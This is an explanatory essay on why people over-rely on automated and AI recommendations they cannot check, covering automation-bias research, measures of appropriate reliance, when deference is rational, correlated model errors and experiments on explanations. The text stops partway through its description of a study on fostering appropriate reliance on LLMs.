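# Over-reliance on automated recommendations by people unable to check them

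## What over-reliance is, and what it means to be unable to check

People over-rely on an automated system when they accept a wrong recommendation, or when they defer to the system even though their own judgment would have been better. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since at least the 1980s, at first among plant operators and airline pilots and more recently among people who use AI. In an ordinary case, a student new to a field asks an AI tool which twenty papers she should read. The tool lists them, with a sentence on why each one matters. She reads them over two months and bases her understanding of the field on them. If the list leaves out the paper that overturned half of the others, she will have trouble noticing, because that would require the knowledge she hoped to get from the list.

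The tool is probably a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can write answers, summaries and reference lists on request, but a likely sequence of words can still be false. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLMs state false content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, which makes the errors hard to detect.

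### Four outcomes

Reliance means acting on a system's recommendation, while trust is a feeling about the system. Either can occur without the other. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom relied on risk-assessment software without much trust in it. They doubted that it predicts a person's future behaviour well, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

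Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance, if she could tell that it was right | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance, if she could tell that it was wrong |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and favours a strict definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will accept correct advice nine times in ten, but she is merely complying. Under this definition, anyone who cannot check the advice cannot rely on it appropriately, even though she may do well by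 following it and may be sensible to do so.

The table also doesn't show what the person would have answered without the system. If she was already going to give a wrong answer and the system gives the same one, the scoring method that Raees and Papangelis call traditional counts her sticking with it as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a newer method in 2023 that excludes this case and counts only people who started with the right answer and gave it up for wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the newer method excludes the case because nobody can infer reliance when the person and the system agreed from the start.

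For this reason most experimenters ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them change their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. The procedure fits a radiologist better than it fits the student, who had no list of her own before she asked, so the stricter score cannot cover her case. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks they knew nothing about. Raees and Papangelis treat this as a weakness, and it is one if the aim is to predict what specialists do. It is less of a problem for studying how people behave when they lack the knowledge to check, although crowd workers have little at stake and may not try very hard.

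### From control rooms to cockpits

Bainbridge (1983) described this difficulty long before chatbots. *Ironies of Automation* discusses industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator monitors it. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then give the operator what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", which is to make sure that the computer is doing the job well. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like at each moment. In some processes this changes constantly, and knowing it takes special training or displays. The computer also weighs more variables than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only assess whether its decisions seem acceptable, using the same human judgment that the engineers had found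 inadequate.

She advised that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. The operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand, and the automated systems depended on those skills. She worried that later generations of operators would not have them. A researcher who learns a field from AI reading lists is in some ways in the same position as those later operators.

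In the 1990s, much of the research concerned aviation, and researchers began to settle on a vocabulary. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for the neglect of automation, which they blamed largely on false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

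Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their co-workers studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Mosier and her colleagues described the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching, meaning that people use it as a shortcut. They distinguished commission errors, in which people do something wrong because the system advised it, from omission errors, in which people miss something because the system did not point it out.

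*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how the group produced both kinds of error in the laboratory. Students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring four gauges and a map, and an automated aid prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six other prompts that contradicted the instruments, each a chance for a commission error. Participants made both kinds of error even though the correct information was on the same screen.

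People can make the same two errors with reading lists. The student makes a commission error when she reads a poor paper because the tool listed it, and an omission error when she never hears about an important paper because the tool left it out. Precision, the share of listed items that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant items that the list contains, measure the corresponding faults in the list itself. The big difference from the NASA experiments is that the student has no accurate gauge to check the list against.

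This difference is one reason to be careful with the word "over-reliance". Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term reflects a misunderstanding of why such errors happen, and that it may lead organisations to choose remedies, such as training and new procedures, that do not address all the causes. The objection seems right if the word is used as an explanation. The word does less harm as a name for the outcome, which is the same whether the person trusted the system too much or had no means of checking it.

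Counts of real incidents have the same ambiguity. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that the number involving over-reliance rose between 2015 and 2025 and made up a sustained share of the total. They used three LLMs to label the entries, and one author validated the ratings. Their criterion was that people relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, which includes both people who could have checked but didn't and people who couldn't have checked.

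### Why a person may be unable to check

Verification means testing a recommendation against evidence that does not come from the system, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure does not count. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given person can verify a given recommendation. It depends on both the person and the recommendation. A specialist with a university library login may need two minutes to verify an answer that her neighbour could not verify in a month. At least four things can hinder verification.

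The most obvious reason people cannot check a recommendation is that they lack expertise. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concerns ASHAs, community health workers in India who may turn to a chatbot for medical guidance. A worker who does not know the right dose cannot tell that the chatbot has given the wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer can also do more harm than rejecting a correct one. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the usual care, but if she acts on an incorrect answer, the patient may get the wrong dose. This difference depends on having a decent alternative to the chatbot, and a newcomer to a research field may have much less to fall back on.

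Harder questions leave more people unable to check the answer. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, compared with 59.1% for a complex one. Some of the questions had only 22 respondents. Participants were judging their own ability and may well have overestimated it, because someone who doesn't know enough to check an answer may not realise that they can't.

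People who have the expertise to check a recommendation may still lack the time. Jovchevski and his co-authors discuss Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military during the Gaza war. Evidence suggests that human analysts frequently approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds on each, which left little time to use whatever they knew about intelligence work. A milder form of the same problem occurs when organisations adopt an AI tool to save time but don't set any aside for checking its output.

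In other cases the evidence exists but the person cannot get to it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes dropped connections, expensive mobile data, a lack of local reference works, and paywalled journals as obstacles in places with poor infrastructure. A capable doctor or engineer there may know which article would settle the question but be unable to open it. An LLM can add to the problem by answering without retrieving documents, because it then shows no sources. This makes it hard for the user to verify the answer or estimate how far to trust it, which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls a "source barrier". Tools that attach links lower this barrier, at least for users who can open them.

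Finally, there may be no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to check the recommendation against. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where over-reliance is harder to detect and may matter more. Often an answer will exist, but only years later. A lender that follows a credit score learns whether a loan was good as the borrower repays or defaults, but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A doctoral student who takes an AI system's suggestion for a thesis topic may need five years to learn whether the topic led anywhere, and will never know how the alternatives would have gone.

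The student with the reading list faces all of these obstacles at once. She does not know enough to judge the papers, and learning enough would take months of reading. Some of the papers are behind paywalls, and experts would not agree on a single correct list of twenty. These obstacles call for different kinds of help. A subscription would get her past the paywalls, for example, but she would still have no ground truth to check the list against.

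### Weak and strong automation bias

Being unable to check also affects whether "bias" is the right word for what a person does. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, people follow the system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, people have looked at the contrary evidence but still follow the system because they give its output more authority than their own assessment.

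Their example of the strong form is a loan officer who judges that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is likely to repay, though he is not confident about it. A scoring system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it because it has usually served him well.

One can object that a person who is unsure of himself and defers to a system with a good record is being rational. The paper gives two replies. The first is that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, regardless of the user's confidence in himself. The second is that the loan officer had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case, because he knew about the gap in the data. The second reply is better. The paper judges whether trust was excessive by whether the decisions were right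 or wrong, and when applied to single decisions, that test can make the same policy of deferring look sound in one case and biased in another. If the officer had not known about the gap, the objection would have much more force.

Both forms require that the contrary evidence was accessible, which the authors define fairly strictly. The person must have been able to recognise that the evidence contradicted the system, with the expertise their role calls for and the best effort one could ask of them. Evidence that would take unreasonable time or effort to reach does not count. The authors therefore decline to call the Lavender approvals automation bias to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, and instead describe them as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

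People who cannot check a recommendation will seldom show the strong form of automation bias, since they have no contrary assessment to override. Some show the weak form. The student could spend an afternoon comparing her list with the bibliography of a recent textbook, and if she has the textbook and never opens it, she has neglected available evidence. But if the only adequate check is to know the field already, her acceptance of a bad list is not automation bias on this definition. It is still over-reliance, because the advice was wrong and she took it. Most of the cases considered here are either of this kind or on its border with the weak form. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that they cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time.

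## When following advice without checking is the better choice

A person who cannot check a recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. If the system is right more often than she is, she will usually do better by following it than by second-guessing it, even though she will then accept all its mistakes. How well she does depends on the system's accuracy, her own accuracy, and whether she doubts the recommendations that are mistaken.

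### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose a system is right on a share *a* of questions. The person accepts a share *r* of its right advice and rejects a share *d* of its wrong advice. Whenever she rejects advice she answers for herself, and is right with probability *h*. Her overall accuracy is:

a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)dh

When the system is right, she can get the right answer by accepting its advice, or by rejecting it and reaching the same answer herself. When the system is wrong, she has to reject the advice and answer correctly herself. The formula assumes that *h* is the same in both cases, which is a simplification, since questions the system gets wrong may be harder for her too. The formula also doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, where rejecting wrong advice automatically gives the right answer.

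For someone who is right 70% of the time on her own, the formula gives these results:

| What she does | System right 90% of the time | System right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rejects 20% of all advice at random | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Ignores the system | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the better system, scattered doubts lower her accuracy by four points. Even fairly sharp doubts raise it by less than one point, because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, which gives her many more chances to reject advice by mistake. Rejecting wrong advice raises her accuracy by (1 − a)dh, and rejecting right advice lowers it by a(1 − r)(1 − h). These balance when her rate of rejecting wrong advice is almost four times her rate of rejecting right advice.

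People may not be that discerning. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. At those rates, the person in the example would score 0.85 with the 90% system, compared with 0.90 for someone who accepts everything. The experiment's four conditions changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. In one condition, participants accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice, while in another they accepted 77.4% and rejected 35.4%.

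The second column of the table might describe the same system on an unfamiliar kind of question. Always following its advice then scores 20 points lower than relying on her own judgment. Even rejecting advice at random helps, as it does whenever *h* is greater than *a*. Whether deferring is sensible can therefore depend on the kind of question.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking can raise *d*, but it takes time and effort. It is worthwhile when the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times the loss avoided, is greater than the time and effort spent. If one in ten papers on the student's reading list is poor, a quick check would catch half of the poor ones, and reading a poor paper wastes four hours, then checking a paper saves her 12 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 4 hours). Spending ten minutes looking for published criticism of the paper would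 be worthwhile, but spending an afternoon would not. If half of the papers were poor, it would be worth spending up to an hour checking each one.

High stakes make a check more valuable only if the check has some chance of catching an error. A health worker who doesn't know the right dose gains nothing by looking longer at the dose a chatbot recommends, however serious a mistake would be.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, applies similar reasoning to whole tools. When a tool extracts fields from documents, checking the output takes much less effort than producing it, so the tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything. When the work is mostly judgment, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool is not worth using.

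*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) puts the rule into a model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In its illustrative example, the system is wrong 35% of the time and a thorough check takes one unit of effort. If redoing the task takes her 2.5 units, catching an error is worth about 8 units to her. A worker who catches one error in six should then skip the thorough check, because it gains her only about 0.5 units for one unit of effort, while a worker who catches two in three gains almost 1.9 units and should do it.

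In the model, someone can also delegate too much without any psychological bias. The worker in the example is right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the system, but she may still prefer to hand over the task unchecked because the effort she saves matters more to her than the lost accuracy. Her employer, who loses more from each mistake, would prefer that she did the work herself. Small differences in checking ability can also move a worker from careful checking to none.

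The model leaves out false alarms, in which a worker rejects a correct output. This amounts to setting *r* to 1 in the formula above, so in the model checking can take effort but can't reduce accuracy. Real people sometimes reject a correct answer after checking it, so checking helps them less than the model implies.

### Judging the result or the policy

Someone who always follows a system that is right 90% of the time will accept wrong advice one time in ten, and if reliance is judged by its outcome, she will count as having over-relied each time. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call this outcome-graded reliance. They object that nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the result is known. They also object that if two identical loan applications get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as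 appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other.

"In Search of Verifiability" favors judging reliance by the person's strategy. Under this standard, called strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if she accepts advice when she can expect the system to outperform her and rejects it otherwise. The paper gives the example of a person who has been right 60% of the time, advised by a system that has been right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of her answer and accepts the system's answer, she has chosen well even if this is the rare case in which the system is wrong.

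A high score for reliance doesn't guarantee good results, either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognize when it is right, and otherwise they answer for themselves. Their outcome-graded reliance is almost perfect, but the system's help raises Avery's accuracy only from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

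The strategy-based definition seems better for judging people, but the outcome-based one is still needed for counting harm. The strategy-based definition depends on what a person can expect of the system, and she may have little evidence for that. She might use the system's past performance, but if she defers on that basis alone, the two together can never be more accurate than the better of them. To do better, she has to know when the system tends to fail. An experienced photographer, for example, knows that automatic exposure often goes wrong in snow and overrides it there. Someone else might know that a cautious system rarely raises a false alarm, and so scrutinise only its negative results.

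### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

How often people follow a system is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They could be right every time if they override only its mistakes, but they would be right a third of the time if they override only its correct answers.

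*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that arises when researchers overlook this. A person working with an AI system often does better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. Yet when researchers count the errors, they find most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. For example, the person in the table who rejects 20% of the 90% system's advice at random accepts 80% of its wrong advice, but she would still do better if she accepted all of its advice.

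To solve this, they define reliance as the probability that a person follows the system when its answer differs from her own. They then compare her score with two others. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the system or always following oneself, whichever is higher. The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer more likely to be right. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person's and the system's answers could add.

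To find out why people fall short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the participants did. Suppose the baseline is 0.90, the benchmark is 0.94, this restricted score is 0.93, and the participants score 0.91. The participants lose 0.01 by following the system too often or too rarely (*reliance loss*) and 0.02 by following it on the wrong questions (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues express both as fractions of the 0.04 gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so here the losses are 25% and 50%.

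One reanalysis covered three earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so simply making them more sceptical would not have helped much.

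In another study, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Always following the system would have been much more accurate than the participants were, in every condition. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also seeing the participants' answers.

The benchmark is demanding because the ideal decision-maker knows how likely each party is to be right on each case. Someone who cannot check the advice may have no way to learn this, so a large discrimination loss doesn't show that she made poor use of what she knew.

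### Why deference can be rational

Philosophers discussed deference to human experts well before they considered machines. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. He could get the evidence for any one of his beliefs, or at least for many of them, but not for all. He argues that a layperson can still have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Her evidence concerns the expert, such as whether he has done the necessary research, not the claim itself.

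Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in "refusing to think for oneself", because someone who always relied on her own judgment would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Even if one person could have done all the work, the result would have been obsolete long before she finished.

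He allows some exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the arguments directly. If the experts are divided, the layperson should suspend judgment where possible. If she cannot find out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer.

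This argument carries over to AI only in part. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. When an LLM answers without showing sources, its user cannot see whether the chain ends in a careful study, a mistaken blog post or nothing. She also cannot assume, as she might of a medical researcher, that it investigated the question. She may still have a good reason to defer, but that reason has to come from evidence of how well the system performs.

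### Choosing an expert without being one

Looking for such evidence raises a problem that Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studies for human experts. A novice hears two putative experts disagree and cannot use her own knowledge of the subject to choose between them. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, she can broadly either assess the issue herself or assess the reliability of the people testifying. Goldman takes the second approach and suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

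A novice often cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or support its conclusion. She can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman treats as a modest sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. An LLM's fluency is weaker evidence still, and a single chatbot has no opponent to raise objections that a novice wouldn't think of.

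Agreement among more experts should raise a person's confidence in a claim only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers may all be as reliable as he is, but hearing from them adds nothing to hearing from him. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a person's confidence, to show that a second expert's agreement strengthens the case only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false.

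If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a system is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, its endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Agreement from a second, equally reliable and independent system would raise it to 94%. But if the second system repeats 90% of the first one's correct endorsements and 75% of its mistaken ones, its agreement raises the probability to only 83%.

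Real systems share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, so better models may not provide independent second opinions. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated direct relationship, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

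The problem also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a novice may not know which model is best. But the results show that 15 matching answers are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. Comparing answers may still be a useful practical check, because disagreement can warn her that something is wrong.

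The nearest equivalents to professional credentials for AI are benchmark scores, independent evaluations and official approval, which let a novice rely on the judgment of people who can check its advice. But a medical degree certifies someone who has learned a body of methods and can usually recognise a case outside her training, while a benchmark score directly shows only how a system did on the questions in the benchmark. These appraisals may also leave out what the novice most needs to know. According to *The Checking Problem*, every pilot reports accuracy, but almost none report whether the system can detect its own errors or whether people can trace its citations.

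**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who cannot assess research can often still find out who paid for it. She can likewise ask who built an AI system, who published its accuracy figures and whether anyone profits from its recommendations. This will help her less when she compares rival products, because their makers all have similar reasons to present them well. It also would not reveal a bias that all the systems picked up from similar training data.

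Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices can use it even if they couldn't have worked out the answers themselves, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether a car runs after a mechanic has worked on it.

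AI systems have one advantage here, because an evaluator can test a system on thousands of questions with known answers, far more than anyone could ask a doctor. But a developer may change the system after the evaluation, and some advice, such as the student's reading list, never becomes easy to check.

### A good average and an unfamiliar question

Over-reliance seems much less of a problem when a person knows that the system is better than she is on the question at hand and nobody better is available. Deferring to it then seems rational, although she should expect to be wrong occasionally. Telling her to think for herself would lower her accuracy.

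A person who cannot check an answer often cannot know how accurate the system is on that question. If a system is right on 95% of familiar questions and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and one question in nine is unfamiliar, it is right 90% of the time overall. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both kinds should follow the system on familiar questions and trust herself on the rest, which would raise her accuracy to 92%. If she cannot tell the two kinds apart, her best simple policy is to always follow the system, which would make her right 90% of the time on average but only half the time on unfamiliar questions.

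This calculation assumes that her questions resemble the ones in the evaluation. If more than about 56% of hers are unfamiliar, always following the system becomes worse than ignoring it. A researcher in a small or new field could easily be in this position without knowing it, and the published 90% figure, though accurate, would be of little use to her. People may also defer too much on difficult questions. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which workers relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them.

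A person with little knowledge has little to lose by deferring to an automated system. If a student would choose well only 20% of the time on her own, a system that is right half the time is a large improvement. She may do better to compare the system with other help she could get, such as a supervisor, a librarian or a recent textbook. If she has none of these, she can follow its recommendations but hold what she learns from them more tentatively, and put off any decision that would be hard to reverse if they turned out to be bad.

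## How people judge an answer they cannot check

A person who asks a chatbot a question has its answer, her existing beliefs about the subject, and a rough idea of how hard it would be to find out more. If checking is too hard, she has to judge the answer by features she can see, such as its length, its tone or the sources it lists. These cues help her only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

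### Deciding whether to check

People usually check an answer only if they suspect it might be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish this suspicion, or scepticism, from verification and reliance. A person may, for example, reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it. In a cooperative conversation, people rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. They may become suspicious because the answer is implausible or contradicts something they know, or because they know that chatbots often get that kind of content, such as citations or figures, wrong. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism, so researchers often don't know whether the people who accepted a wrong answer had any doubts about it.

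People who already have a view can compare the answer with it, but this can mislead them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six tricky multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of them. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito, but the right answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the wrong answer. This may be because the wrong answers resembled things that people half remember, such as that mosquitoes cause many deaths.

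Participants could also search the web or ask other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked less if they generally trusted chatbots, and more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. The experiment may overstate how often people check, since every page of it had a search button.

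Checking didn't always help. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Someone who cannot tell a good source from a bad one may check a false claim and end up more convinced of it.

### The cost of verification

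Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, though psychologists often attribute it to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. A person can accept the advice, check it, or do the task herself, and she picks whichever seems to offer the most for the effort. An explanation from the system is more likely to change her choice if it makes checking much easier than doing the task, and probably won't if checking takes about as much effort.

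One experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

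In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). People can solve a small maze quickly without help, so the route saves them little time. In a large maze, tracing the route is much quicker than searching for the exit.

Another group received the route in words, as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information, but participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. They over-relied about as much as people who had no explanation. Participants over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory study, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the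 result suggests that people will reject advice when they can easily see that it is wrong.

The maze experiments varied the effort of checking but not the knowledge it required, since everyone knows that a path cannot go through a wall. The results may not apply to someone who lacks the knowledge to check, such as a health worker who doesn't know the right dose.

### Explanations that allow verification

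Fok and Weld propose, more generally, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare helpful explanations to solutions to certain computer science problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a way to do it may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

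Most explanations from AI systems instead describe what influenced the answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that look alike. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, a system answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, which settles the question. Asked whether a film review is positive, a system answers that it is and highlights some admiring phrases about the special effects. The review does contain those phrases, but it ends by calling the film terrible. To find this out, the reader has to read the whole review, as she would have done without the system.

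To support the theory, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether explanations let people verify the system's answer. They judged that explanations did so in five tasks, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other tasks, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern fits the theory well, but it would be stronger evidence if people who did not know the results had sorted the tasks, because whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment.

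An explanation can also let a reader verify one claim but not another. A route through a maze can show that an exit is reachable, but the reader can't tell whether it is the nearest exit without seeing the routes to the others. Similarly, the tool's sentence about each paper on the student's reading list may help her confirm that the paper is relevant, but not that the tool chose the best twenty.

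The reader also needs some knowledge of her own. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into how groups solve problems. One condition for a group to adopt a correct solution is that the members who couldn't find it know enough to recognise it. A mathematician can verify a complete mathematical proof, but most other people can't, even if it looks impressive to them. An explanation that a reader cannot follow may still persuade her.

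### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading an LLM's explanation. Their 301 participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants probably knew too little to answer the exam questions themselves.

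The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer being correct. Users don't normally see this number. The researchers then measured how often the models' confidence and the participants' estimates were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while the participants' estimates scored only 59% or 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained a good deal of information about the models' mistakes that readers could not get from the explanations.

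In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Participants were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and his co-authors note a similar bias in academic peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length adds no information.

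Wording strongly affected participants' confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure". The researchers had chosen these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence, so the wording was not informative. They then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, to simulate a model that expresses doubt when it should. In these cases participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording can therefore be a useful cue if developers make it depend on a good measure of the model's confidence.

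However, this did not make the participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They could now tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to give better ones. Across the exam-question experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time and the rejected answers 39%. A warning is useful to someone who knows so little mainly if she can leave the question open or ask someone else.

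### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. One said they would be able to rely on ChatGPT more if it gave more explanation. Participants also looked for sources and lost confidence when answers contradicted themselves. The researchers then tested these features in an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM named Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance to control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources.

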